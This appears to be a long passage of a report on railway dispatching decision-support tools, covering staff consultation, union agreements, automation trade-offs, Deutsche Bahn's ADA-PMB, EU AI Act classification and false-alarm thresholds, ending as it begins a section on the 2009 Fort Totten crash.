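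The simulator must not repeat the tool's errors. If it also includes the freight train that never ran, a correct rejection will look like a mistake. The railway should replay a sample of accepted recommendations too, because staff may be following bad advice as well as rejecting good advice. Finally, it should judge dispatchers by what they could have known at the time, since a train that breaks down ten minutes later can make a sensible decision look foolish.

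### Blame and performance records

This comparison does not require names, but managers could still use a log of overrides against individuals. When Charles asked what people used, or would use, Train Graph for, seven new users mentioned working out who was responsible for a delay, and two respondents mentioned checking that their train running controllers were doing their job. Staff may therefore be right to suspect that managers will also use a planning tool to monitor them.

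A railway can reduce this fear by grouping overrides by situation, keeping names out of routine reports and setting a date for deleting the records. Investigators may still need to identify people after a serious incident, so staff should know in advance who can authorise that.

Blame also affects how people use the tool. If managers question every rejected recommendation but never an accepted one, dispatchers have a reason to accept advice they doubt. Investigators should ask the same questions whether the dispatcher accepted or rejected the advice. Legal liability is a separate matter, but staff will notice how their managers react long before a case reaches court.

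### Skilled work and jobs

Dispatchers told Kopp and colleagues that good decisions need a certain gut feeling. Some of this is knowledge that a data file doesn't contain. After an accident, for example, a dispatcher has to judge how far to trust a report from a driver who may be in shock.

The developers had planned to show which factors led to each suggestion, but dispatchers had little enthusiasm for this, saying they would have no time to read detailed explanations during a disruption. Kopp and colleagues also think that such explanations can seem to devalue dispatchers' intuition by implying that a formula could replace it. If so, a railway that responds to such resistance with more explanation may make it worse.

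There is some evidence that a tool can improve people's results while leaving them with a poorer grasp of the work. Charles gave 60 people with no signalling experience a series of disruptions at a station and asked them to find new platforms for the trains. Each used a printed list, a paper graph or an electronic graph with some automation. In the last disruption, 19 of the 20 people with the electronic graph found the best solution, compared with eight who used the paper graph and two who used the list. Half of the list group did not complete that scenario. Yet the list group understood the task better overall. The session lasted only half an hour, so it cannot show how such a tool affects experienced signallers over several years.

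Fear for jobs is harder to measure. Kopp and colleagues raise the possibility that dispatchers keep their knowledge to themselves to remain irreplaceable. They add that people often cannot put such knowledge into words even when they want to. A developer who gets a vague answer should not assume that the dispatcher is obstructing the project.

British signallers had a concrete reason to connect new tools with job losses. Charles describes Network Rail's plan to replace many hundreds of signal boxes with a small number of control centres, where automation would play a large part. An employer with such a plan will not convince staff that the software is only there to help just by saying so.

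Staff with secure jobs can still have other reasons to resist change, however. An employee of the Swedish Transport Administration said that nobody there worried about losing their job, but that people resisted digital change by waiting to see what happened (Molin and Norrman Brandt, 2023, in *Transformational Change and Digitalization*).

### What unions and employers have agreed

EVG's *Erfolge der Tarifrunde 2025* (2025) lists what the German rail union obtained in its pay settlement with Deutsche Bahn. Income rises by 6.5%, or 9.1% for shift workers, including additional payments, and jobs are secure until the end of 2027. A decision support tool introduced in 2026 may not affect staffing until 2028, after this guarantee has expired. Staff also need to know whether a guarantee protects their present job, location and pay grade, or only employment somewhere in the company.

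An agreement with one union may not cover everyone who uses a tool. Deutsche Bahn's *Informationen zur Tarifrunde 2025* reports that the union EVG's agreements cover about 192,000 employees. By law, only the agreement of the union with the most members applies in each of the company's establishments. The drivers' union GDL reached a separate settlement on 26 February 2026, after 14 days of negotiation. GDL (2026) describes strikes and court defeats for the employer over the previous eight years. A tool that sends a dispatcher's decisions to drivers may therefore affect people covered by different agreements, whose unions have had very different relations with the company.

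In Germany, the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. This rule would normally cover a log of overrides by named dispatchers. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, an annotated model agreement from a publicly funded research project, explains how the council's rights fit with the European Union's AI Act. It is for companies in general, and presents Deutsche Telekom as an example of regulating AI through dialogue.

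Swedish law requires an employer to negotiate with the unions before deciding on an important change, but the employer can go ahead if the talks fail. Britain has no general right of co-determination like Germany's, so how much influence rail staff have depends more on what their unions have agreed with each company. "Consultation" can therefore mean that staff can block the recording of individual performance in one country but only object to it in another.

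### Why Swedish projects stalled

A right to negotiate does not guarantee that control room staff will influence the design of a tool. In 2020, Molin and Norrman Brandt interviewed 15 people who worked on strategy and digital change at the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's state roads and railways. One said forward-looking ideas stalled with middle managers. Business developers planned five to ten years ahead, while line managers planned one or two. Interviewees also said the organisation rewarded managers for meeting local targets, which gave them little reason to spend staff time on a project for the whole administration.

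*Navigating Change* (Molin and Norrman Brandt, 2025) reports 18 further interviews with project managers, IT specialists and similar staff. One interviewee described a digital graph for train control that the administration had decided on two decades earlier and planned to have working by 2018. It was still not in place at the time of the interviews, in the winter of 2021–22. The interviewee blamed a poor understanding of how to manage change. Others described railway planning projects with moving deadlines, too few resources and little coordination, so resistance from traffic controllers is at most part of the explanation for the delays.

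These interviewees wanted clearer direction from the top. In *Context Adaptation in Public Administration Change Processes*, Ekendahl, Bäckström and Norrman interviewed 21 people at the same administration in 2022 and 2023 and reported different complaints from control centre staff. Operational staff often heard about changes by email and received IT systems that were already finished. They gave feedback afterwards, but thought the administration acted on it too slowly. Staff who passed on their colleagues' feedback were unsure where to send it once a project had ended.

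The two complaints are compatible, because senior managers can decide which projects have priority and still let control room staff change how a tool works. Finding time is harder, because control centres run day and night and managers can never gather everyone at once. One senior manager described a trap in which overstretched staff ask for a change that nobody has time to make.

### Consulting staff step by step

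Consultation should start before the railway chooses a tool and include people from every job and shift that the tool will affect. Each group should be asked separately, because with Train Graph the controllers' approval would have hidden the problems in the signal boxes. Those consulted should include sceptics as well as volunteers. Line managers also have to take part, since they decide who can leave a desk to attend.

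The first meeting with staff should be about their work, before anyone discusses the software. Staff can describe which decisions are difficult, what information arrives by phone and which records are often wrong. Someone who knew the freight bookings at Tyne Docks could have explained the false conflicts before Network Rail paid for a screen that displayed them. Staff should then try a prototype with real traffic data while the supplier can still change the software, and try it again shortly before it goes live.

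The railway should say from the start what staff can change. Staff might decide the display layout, the list of reasons for an override and when alerts appear. They might advise on the choice of supplier but have no vote. Safety rules may be fixed. If managers have already signed the contract, they should say so, because people who spend weeks discussing a settled question are unlikely to volunteer again.

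A staff veto works best when it depends on conditions both sides have agreed in advance. For example, staff representatives could delay the tool's introduction if more than one in five conflict warnings proves false during a four-week trial, or if signallers cannot finish their other work on time. Managers can hear objections and ignore them if staff have no veto, but with an unlimited veto one group could block a useful tool to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute.

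Every objection needs an answer that the person who raised it can find. A simple list can record each objection, who is dealing with it, the deadline for a reply, and the decision with its reasons. A refusal with a reason, such as "We will not change this, because the signalling rules forbid it", is better than no reply. The person in charge of the list should stay in post after the project team leaves, because daily use will reveal new faults.

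### Does participation improve use?

Most of the evidence concerns what people say about a change. Ekendahl and colleagues found that operational staff with a role in projects or training were more positive than their colleagues, although even they wanted more influence. Only three people had such a role, compared with six who did not, and the three may already have been more positive before they took it on. The study did not measure how anyone used a tool.

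Interviewees in the 2025 study said the introduction of digital tools improved because all traffic management staff received training and could try new tools safely, and managers took courses on handling resistance. Molin and Norrman Brandt did not interview traffic controllers for that study or measure how often controllers used the tools. The measures were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Dutch control staff ranked user involvement among the most important conditions for introducing ATO, which shows that they want it but not what effect it has.

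Charles reports that British signallers had developed their own graph for managing platforms, and those who used it could plan and handle disruption more easily than those who worked from lists. Signalling experts and focus groups then helped define the electronic version that did well in the experiment. This suggests that staff can contribute good designs. But the experiment compared displays, not ways of designing them, so a display designed without signallers might have done just as well.

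Staff may also use a tool more without using it better. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are good and 10 are bad. Before a consultation, dispatchers accept 63 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. Afterwards, they accept 86 and 9. Acceptance has risen from 65% to 95%, but dispatchers now follow nearly all the bad advice. This could happen if people who helped to build a tool became too attached to it to notice its faults.

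A railway with several control centres could test this by introducing the same tool at all of them but randomly choosing which ones help design it. It would then compare how often staff at each centre accept good advice and reject bad advice. Every centre would have to receive the same software improvements, or the comparison would mix the effect of a better tool with the effect of being consulted.

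## Deciding what the tool may do and who answers for the result

A railway has to decide what a tool may do without a person's approval. If software predicts that two trains will reach a junction together, it can show the expected times, warn the dispatcher or change the train order itself. Giving the tool more to do reduces staff workload while it performs well, but staff may then have less time to act and a poorer grasp of the traffic when it goes wrong.

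### From showing to acting

| What the tool may do | Example at the junction | What staff must still know | Time they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show information | Displays both trains' expected times | How to spot the conflict and solve it | Enough to notice, plan and act |
| Warn | Marks the conflict | How to solve it, and which conflicts the tool cannot detect | Enough to plan and act |
| Offer several options | Lists ways to hold or reroute either train | What each option would do, and whether a better one is missing | Enough to compare and act |
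| Recommend one | Proposes that the faster train goes first | What bad advice looks like, and how to find an alternative | Enough to check the advice and replan if it is bad |
| Act unless stopped | Will change the order in two minutes | What the tool is about to do, when, and how to stop it | Enough to finish the whole check before the deadline |
| Act alone | Changes the order | Whether the tool still works properly, and how to take over | Enough to discover an error and limit its effects |

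The biggest change comes when a tool no longer waits for approval and instead acts unless the dispatcher cancels its plan before a countdown ends. If the dispatcher is on the phone and misses the countdown, the plan goes ahead, whereas a missed recommendation leaves the trains in their existing order. Letting the tool act without approval may be acceptable when a wrong order delays trains by a minute or two, but it is riskier where the data often lacks recent track closures.

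A stop button also gives dispatchers less control than it seems to, because after pressing it they have to solve the original conflict with less time left. A railway that sets a two-minute countdown therefore needs to know whether staff can find another plan after stopping the tool at the last moment.

A tool's authority can vary with the situation. It could change a train's platform by itself in normal running but only recommend changes during a closure. Staff would then have to know which rule applies at any moment, and the display would have to make that obvious.

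### Gains in routine work and losses after a failure

More automation is expected to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it against later criticism in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

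Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees from least to most automatic, ranked the results as well, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the rankings matched completely, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Results while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
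| Results by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages support the expected trade-off, although the result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. They measure how consistently results moved in one direction, so a railway can't use them to estimate minutes of delay. All but four of the experiments used students.

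The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where more automation meant choosing an action for people instead of just analysing information. On a railway, the equivalent difference is between recommending a train order and warning of a conflict. The correlation was 0.68 for routine results and −0.90 for results after a breakdown. But only two of the six experiments measured results after a breakdown, so the second correlation is much less certain than it looks.

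In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. With more support, they responded no worse when a valve failed to close, and one measure of their awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that human performance in complex systems is hard to predict because these systems differ in kind from simple ones.

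Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed while the support system kept working. The railway equivalent would be testing how dispatchers handle broken points with a tool that gives good advice, when the question is how they handle bad advice. The study also didn't measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but they don't show that the effect occurs among professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question. A railway therefore has to find out how its own dispatchers cope when a tool they are used to recommends the wrong order or stops working.

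### One conflict in a German control centre

DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant, ADA-PMB, recommends one action and leaves the decision to staff. In an example from Zieger and Richta, an on-time train conflicts at a station with a faster train that is three minutes late, and ADA-PMB recommends that the faster train overtake.

1. **Data.** The software takes a snapshot of the track layout, closures, timetable, train positions and the routes that signallers have already set.
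2. **Optimisation.** It works out which routes and speeds are possible for each train, then searches for the plan with the least total delay at passenger stops, taking train priorities into account. The search may last no more than 60 seconds.
3. **Recommendation.** The software uses the plan only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible one. It checks the plan against what has happened since the snapshot, then shows the two trains, the place, the overtaking move and the time left to arrange it.
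4. **Dispatcher's decision.** The dispatcher reads the recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains in the main control system and decides whether the move makes sense.
5. **Signaller's check.** If the dispatcher agrees, they phone the signaller, who checks that the movement is safe.
6. **Execution.** The signaller sets the routes, and the interlocking blocks any that conflict.

The search starts with hints from the previous solution. For trains that this solution doesn't cover, a machine-learning model suggests speeds. According to Richta (2025), who heads the team at DB InfraGO, this improves performance by up to about 10%. The team also tried machine learning for train order but found no significant improvement and does not use it. The optimiser can depart from the hints, so a poor one should mainly slow the search.

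Bad data is a more likely source of bad advice. The 10% limit applies to the railway as the software represents it, so a plan can meet the limit and still send a train towards a closed track. Railway Gazette International (2025) calls accurate data on maintenance and closures critical.

The phone call is another weakness. Zieger and Richta report that some recommendations go unused because of the procedure, especially when there are many conflicts and staff are under heavy stress, which is when the tool is supposed to help most. DB InfraGO planned to put recommendations on the main dispatching screens by December 2026 and to start replacing the calls with digital messages in 2027. A recommendation accepted by the dispatcher would then appear on the signaller's screen for the signaller to accept or reject, and the two would talk only if they disagreed.

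Parts of the line from Munich to Lindau have no separate dispatcher. Richta told Railway Gazette International that the signaller there receives the recommendation, makes the decision and carries out the safety check. The interlocking still protects against conflicting routes, but no second person considers whether the advice makes sense.

### From the Berlin pilot to four regions

Before ADA-PMB, the company tried a program that solved conflicts two trains at a time, using rules agreed with operating staff (Richta, Rittner and Große, 2022, *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB*). A year-long field test in 2011 and 2012 suggested that it was useful, but the company never adopted it for dispatching. The program's algorithms have supplied speed advice to drivers since 2018.

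The first ADA-PMB pilot began on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway, where all trains run at similar speeds. Later pilots added lines that carry a mix of fast, local and freight trains. The dates and numbers below come from Richta.

| Start | Area | Trains a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Berlin S-Bahn, east–west lines | About 1,170 |
| November 2022 | Frankfurt–Hanau | About 500 |
| April 2023 | Stuttgart–Plochingen | About 950 |
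| July 2023 | Frankfurt–Riedstadt-Goddelau | Over 2,200 |
| October 2023 | Munich S-Bahn, central section | About 900 |
| October 2024 | Löhne–Bad Bentheim | Over 760 |
| March 2025 | Munich–Lindau | No figure |
| May 2025 | Hanau–Flieden | About 500 |

The list of launches makes the tool's reach look larger than it was. The Berlin pilot grew to more than 1,800 trains a day in May 2024, but Richta's slides from September 2025 mark it as ended and give no reason. In November 2025, Railway Gazette International listed four active regions: routes around Frankfurt, Munich–Lindau, Stuttgart–Plochingen and North Rhine-Westphalia. Neither the Berlin nor the Munich S-Bahn was among them.

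### How often staff followed the advice

The published figures cover recommendations about which train should go first where lines merge in the Frankfurt area. Trains ran as ADA-PMB suggested in 7,183 cases and differently in 3,048, so decisions matched the advice about 70% of the time. Some of these matches may be coincidental, because a dispatcher can choose the same order without looking at the tool.

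Trains that ran in the suggested order kept better time than those that did not, by about 100 seconds on average. The effect varied widely between locations. It was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station.

Dispatchers chose when to follow the advice, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the situation. They may have departed from it mainly in difficult situations, when delays would have been worse anyway. Some trains would also have run in the same order without the tool. Multiplying 100 seconds by 7,183 cases therefore doesn't show that the tool saved 200 hours of delay.

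German Data Science Days' *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024), a presentation by Deutsche Bahn staff, already gave the same 70% and 100 seconds in March 2024, so those figures can't describe how the tool performed on lines that joined later.

Neither presentation breaks down the reasons for rejecting advice. Dispatchers can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but this feedback is anonymous and voluntary. Besides the slow procedure, distrust after an error may play a part. *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) describes how people may expect too much of an AI tool at first and then lose all trust after one mistake. How much this contributed to the 3,048 cases is unknown.

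### KI-Dispo helps a different dispatcher

Deutsche Bahn has two dispatching tools with similar-sounding purposes. ADA-PMB advises dispatchers at the infrastructure company, who must treat all train operators equally. KI-Dispo advises dispatchers at a train operator, who look after the company's own trains and passengers.

KI-Dispo uses reinforcement learning and a simulation of the railway. It proposes ways to prevent conflicts and can show the effect of an action up to an hour ahead. According to German Data Science Days, the dispatcher keeps full authority. Richta and colleagues also mention 2021 reports of success with machine learning for the operator's dispatchers at the Stuttgart S-Bahn.

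KI-Dispo is meant to improve punctuality for passengers, while ADA-PMB minimises delay across all the trains in an area, so the results of one can't be used as evidence for the other. An operator might want to hold a train for a connection even if this delays another company's train behind it, and someone still has to settle that disagreement.

The 2024 presentation gives no figure for the delay minutes that KI-Dispo saves, and any such figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Suppose a train arrives eight minutes late after a dispatcher follows the tool's advice, and the simulator predicts that it would otherwise have been eleven minutes late. The company could report a saving of three minutes, but nobody observed the eleven-minute delay. If the simulator overestimated that delay by two minutes, the real saving was one minute. The total also grows if the company counts the same three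 minutes again at each of the next five stops. A railway comparing suppliers should ask what baseline they measured savings against, how many recommendations were rejected and how each minute was counted.

### Sending decisions straight to the signal box

DB InfraGO has also studied an "autopilot for signal boxes", which would send dispatching decisions to the signalling equipment automatically. At present, a signaller turns the timetable into a routing plan that specifies which routes the equipment should set for each train. When a dispatcher changes the train order, the dispatcher and signaller usually agree the change by phone, and staff enter it separately in the dispatching and signalling systems.

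The proposal would replace this work with two programs in electronic and digital signal boxes. One would convert the dispatching system's timetable into routing plans. The other would check whether each plan is feasible and pass it to the control equipment. A preliminary project confirmed that this could work in principle, but by July 2025 DB InfraGO had not finished assessing the operational benefits in detail.

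The second program would take over the signallers' safety check of whether a train may use the infrastructure on its route. An interlocking covers only part of this check. It can establish that a track is free and the points are in position, but an electric train could still be heading for a track without overhead wires. An automatic check could catch this more reliably than a tired signaller, provided its data on the train and the track is correct.

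The change could also remove the signaller's chance to object for other reasons. Zieger and Richta expect signallers to phone when they have better local knowledge, for example about a set of points that has been causing trouble all morning. If the equipment sets the route within seconds of a dispatcher's decision, the signaller may learn of the decision too late to object.

There are good arguments for the link. An overloaded signaller can't make every change a dispatcher wants. Busy staff often update only the signalling system, which leaves the dispatching system with poorer data. With the link, staff would enter each change only once, which would avoid this problem and could improve ADA-PMB's input. DB InfraGO also expects that one signaller could cover a larger area, but fewer people would then be available to take over if the link failed.

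How much authority the software gains from the link depends on whether a dispatcher approves each decision before it reaches the signal box. If one does, the tool still only recommends, and the link saves a phone call. DB InfraGO is also developing an AI-based traffic management system that would produce new decisions at short intervals. If those went directly to the signal box, software would choose the train order, check it and carry it out. The railway should decide separately whether to allow this, because approving a faster connection does not settle whether a person should still approve the decision.

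### When human oversight is nominal

Human oversight exists in name only when a person approves a decision but has no realistic chance to judge it. Suppose a dispatcher has four minutes to act on a recommendation. They need 20 seconds to notice it, 40 to find the trains, 60 to check the advice and 60 to phone the signaller, who needs another 30 to check and set the route. That takes three and a half minutes, so the dispatcher can handle one recommendation properly. If two arrive together, the dispatcher finishes the second phone call after six minutes, which is too late.

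Digital messages would help by removing the search and the phone call. The dispatcher would then need 80 seconds for each recommendation and could deal with two in time. A third would still be late unless the dispatcher skipped the check and accepted all three, which would take about a minute. The new system would make it quicker to pass on a decision but not to judge one. The log would not distinguish the three unchecked approvals from careful ones.

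If one of the three turned out to be wrong, it would be unfair to blame the dispatcher just for pressing "accept". Investigators should first establish what was on the screen and how long the dispatcher had to decide. A railway can also agree in advance who will answer for different kinds of failure, although a court may divide liability differently.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it first |
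|---|---|
| A known closure was missing from the data | The department that supplies closure data |
| The data was correct but the software misapplied a rule | The developer and whoever approved the software |
| The dispatcher had time to check and ignored a closure shown on the screen | The dispatcher |
| More recommendations arrived than one person could check | The managers who set staffing levels and the tool's authority |
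| The signaller skipped a required check despite having time for it | The signaller |

Staff also need enough knowledge to judge the advice. Richta argues that people who use a neural network should know what data it learned from, how accurate it is likely to be and when they cannot use it. Richta advises railways to consider whether they need a fallback that works without AI, and staff qualified to use it. If nobody in the control centre can still dispatch by hand, the right to reject advice is of little use during a busy hour.

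If staff can't check the advice in time, a railway can reduce the number of recommendations, add staff or show the advice earlier. It could also let the tool act alone on low-risk decisions, with the railway accepting responsibility for the results. That would be more honest than having a dispatcher approve advice they don't have time to check.

### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the European Union's 2024 AI Act in July 2026. The Act reserves its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. Whether a rail tool is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a *safety component*, meaning it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or its failure would endanger them.

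Under the 2026 regulation, software does not perform a safety function if it is intended only to assist users, optimise performance or make a service more efficient. This probably describes ADA-PMB, which is meant to reduce delay. Its failure is also unlikely to endanger anyone directly as long as the signaller's check and the interlocking remain in place. An AI program that took over the signaller's safety check would be much more likely to count as a safety component. Software with fixed rules might fall outside the Act, but it would still have to comply with railway safety law.

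Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to products covered by the rail interoperability directive, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's requirements are instead supposed to reach these products through future rail legislation. The Act also lists AI safety components in road traffic and electricity supply as high-risk, but that list does not mention railways.

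As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both are sensible standards for a control room, but neither directly binds a company that uses AI in a rail safety component.

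Since February 2025, organisations have had a duty to promote *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. At first, they had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of it. Since the July 2026 amendment, they have had to take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A general online course might satisfy this duty without preparing a dispatcher to recognise bad advice. Read literally, the Act applies the duty to an ordinary dispatching assistant but not to a high-risk rail safety component.

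| AI tool | Likely status | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends train orders to reduce delay | Not high-risk | AI literacy duty applies |
| Checks whether a train may safely use a route | Rail safety component | Railway safety law applies, but most of the AI Act does not apply directly |
| Evaluates dispatchers' performance | High-risk, under the rules on employment | AI literacy duty applies now, high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 |

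The last row could apply to a railway that uses AI to rank dispatchers by their overrides. A simple log that counts overrides is probably not an AI system, but data protection and employment law still apply to it. The Act also allows member states to keep rules that protect workers better, such as Germany's rules on works councils.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the EU postponed its deadlines partly because technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. For now, railways that want detailed requirements for human oversight therefore have to write their own.

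### Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its rail regulator, ORR, applies the same safety law to AI as to other equipment, so the company introducing a tool has to identify and control the risks. This law can cover a dispatching assistant whether or not it is classed as a safety component, but it gives companies fewer specific rules on AI than the AI Act does.

The US Federal Railroad Administration's rules for computer-based signalling and train control systems predate the current wave of AI, but they include a warning about over-reliance and require designers to give operators an active role. They concern equipment that controls train movements, so they may not cover a tool that only recommends the order in which trains should run. If the tool later sent its decisions directly to the signals, it would be much harder to argue that the rules did not apply.

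## Setting alerts so that staff keep responding

Even a tool that is only allowed to warn staff can take up a lot of their time. A station supervisor who has checked the track after 50 camera alerts and found nobody there will probably check more slowly the next time, or not at all. The railway can make the software less sensitive, but it will miss more trespassers. The best balance between false alerts and missed trespassers depends mainly on how rare trespassing is and on the consequences of each kind of error.

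### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists and engineers analyse this choice with *signal detection theory*. A detector measures something, such as the temperature of an axle bearing, and issues an alert if the measurement passes a threshold. There are four possible results.

| | Real problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

The temperatures of healthy and failing bearings overlap, because a healthy one may be hot from the sun and a failing one may not yet be hot on the outside. A lower threshold catches more failing bearings but also stops more trains that have healthy bearings. A railway needs better information to reduce both errors, for example from a second sensor or several readings of the same bearing.

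### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose camera software checks the track 100,000 times, and a person is on it in 20 of those checks. The software detects the person in 19 of the 20 (95%) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,980, which gives 19 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 19/1,019, or about 2%. A supervisor who follows up every alert will find nobody on the track about 98 times out of 100, even though the software is right in 99% of all checks.

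Most of these alerts are false because so few checks show a real person. If 200 of the checks had shown one, the same software would have given 190 true alerts and 998 false ones, so 16% of its alerts would have been true. A trial with many staged trespassers can therefore make alerts look much more reliable than they will be in service.

Suppose every alert goes through a second, independent check before it reaches staff. This check passes 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

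| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 19 | About 1,000 | 2% | 1 |
| Both checks | About 17 | About 50 | 25% | About 3 |

The second check removes 950 false alerts but misses two more real events. If staff respond promptly to every alert, it makes safety worse. If they respond to only 80% of unfiltered alerts, the check helps the railway deal with more real events only if they respond to more than 89% of filtered ones. That seems achievable when they receive 67 alerts instead of 1,019, but the railway would have to measure their response rate to confirm this.

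The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A shadow that misleads one program will probably mislead another that uses the same image. Radar, or a person looking at the picture, is more likely to catch the error.

The proportion of true alarms depends on how a true alarm is defined. The trade magazine Railway Age published 2022 results from the American freight railway Norfolk Southern with Keppen's commentary *The 65-Degree Question*. The railway had 2.2 billion bearing temperature readings, and the resulting alarms led crews to stop trains 618 times. In 84 of these cases, the railway removed a car with an overheated bearing. In another 181, equipment was damaged but the railway resolved the problem. So 14% of these alarms were true if only removed cars count, and 43% if the other damage counts as well.

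The magazine also put the odds of a derailment caused by a failed bearing at one in a million. It divided the 242 cars removed that year, including those found by other means, by the number of readings, which actually gives one in nine million. Neither figure is the chance of a derailment, because each bearing passes many detectors and the calculation leaves out failures that no detector caught.

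### Setting the threshold from costs

A threshold can be worked out from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, given what the detector has measured. C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and correct outcomes cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

- (1 − *p*) × C_false if the tool issues an alert
- *p* × C_miss if it stays silent

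An alert is the cheaper choice when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false. Rearranged, the rule is to alert when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose an unnecessary stop causes 30 minutes of delay, and a missed bearing failure does as much harm as 2,970 minutes of delay. The tool should alert staff to stop the train if the probability of failure is above 30/3,000, or 1%. Of the alerts sent right at that threshold, about 99 out of 100 will be false. The railway can therefore be right to send alerts even if staff correctly observe that most are false.

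The estimated harm from a false alarm should include its effect on later alerts. If each unnecessary stop also makes crews slower to react to the next alert, and this does as much harm as another 30 minutes of delay, the threshold rises to about 2%. This effect is the hardest part of the harm to estimate, and a project team can easily leave it out.

Different responses need different thresholds. If having an analyst check the bearing's earlier readings is equivalent to losing three minutes, the threshold for requesting that check is only about 0.1%. This is why mild warnings go to a desk and severe ones go straight to the train, an arrangement that works only if someone at the desk has time to look.

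Norfolk Southern's figures for 2022 imply that for every stop that led to a car being removed, about six did not. If repairs made without removing a car had no value, the stops were worthwhile on average as long as catching one overheated bearing was worth more than avoiding six unnecessary stops. But this average does not show whether to lower the alert threshold, because the additional alerts would come from cooler bearings and would probably be correct less often.

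### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

In the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two kinds of behaviour. *Compliance* means responding when a tool issues an alert. *Reliance*, which Meyer uses in a narrower sense than usual, means carrying on with other work when the tool is silent. A signaller who looks at the track after every camera alert but also keeps checking the picture between alerts shows high compliance and little reliance.

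False alarms should mainly make staff less responsive to alerts, while misses should mainly make them less willing to assume that no alert means no problem. If a camera misses a trespasser, the signaller has a reason to watch the picture more often but no reason to ignore the next alert. The extra watching takes time from other work, even if the signaller catches everything the camera misses.

The two effects partly overlap. In a 2007 laboratory experiment with 32 students, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms weakened both responses to alerts and reliance on silence, while misses seemed to affect only reliance on silence. Frequent false alarms also hurt overall performance more than frequent misses did. People who see a tool make obvious mistakes may conclude that it is unreliable in general.

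Professionals do not always react this way. In 2009, Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting courses at American air traffic control centres. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. A dispatcher who can already see a conflict developing may cope with false warnings just as well. That is less likely with a hot bearing, which nobody in the control centre can see.

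### Can a poor aid be worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. This threshold is approximate because it is the point where a line fitted through widely scattered results crosses from benefit to harm. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a range of 70 to 75%.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment with shapes is consistent with such a limit but does not show where it lies, because only the 50% aid, and not the 82% aid, slowed students down overall. In a second experiment, they randomly mixed suggestions from three aids of different reliability. The aid's reliability then mattered less, and whether the particular suggestion was right mattered more. Control room staff who receive alerts from several tools in one list may have similar trouble learning which tool deserves attention.

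A railway should not make 70% reliability a rule for alerts. In these experiments, reliability usually means the share of all judgements that are correct, and the problems to be detected are common. The camera software in the example above is 99% reliable by that measure, yet only 2% of its alerts are true. Requiring 70% of alerts to be true would also be a mistake, since an alert with a 5% chance of preventing a death may be well worth sending.

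Staff also judge an aid's reliability partly by what they are told about it. Zhang and colleagues cite a simulated warehouse task by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which every participant used an aid that was right 75% of the time. People who had been told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% came closer to the true figure. This suggests that quoting a percentage once is not enough, and that staff should see regular counts of true and false alerts. It does not justify exaggerating reliability, because staff who work with a tool for years will find out.

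### Fort Totten: 8,000 alarms a week

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train in automatic mode hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the circuit that detects trains on that section of track had wrongly indicated that the section was vacant. The control system therefore commanded the following train to travel at 55 mph.

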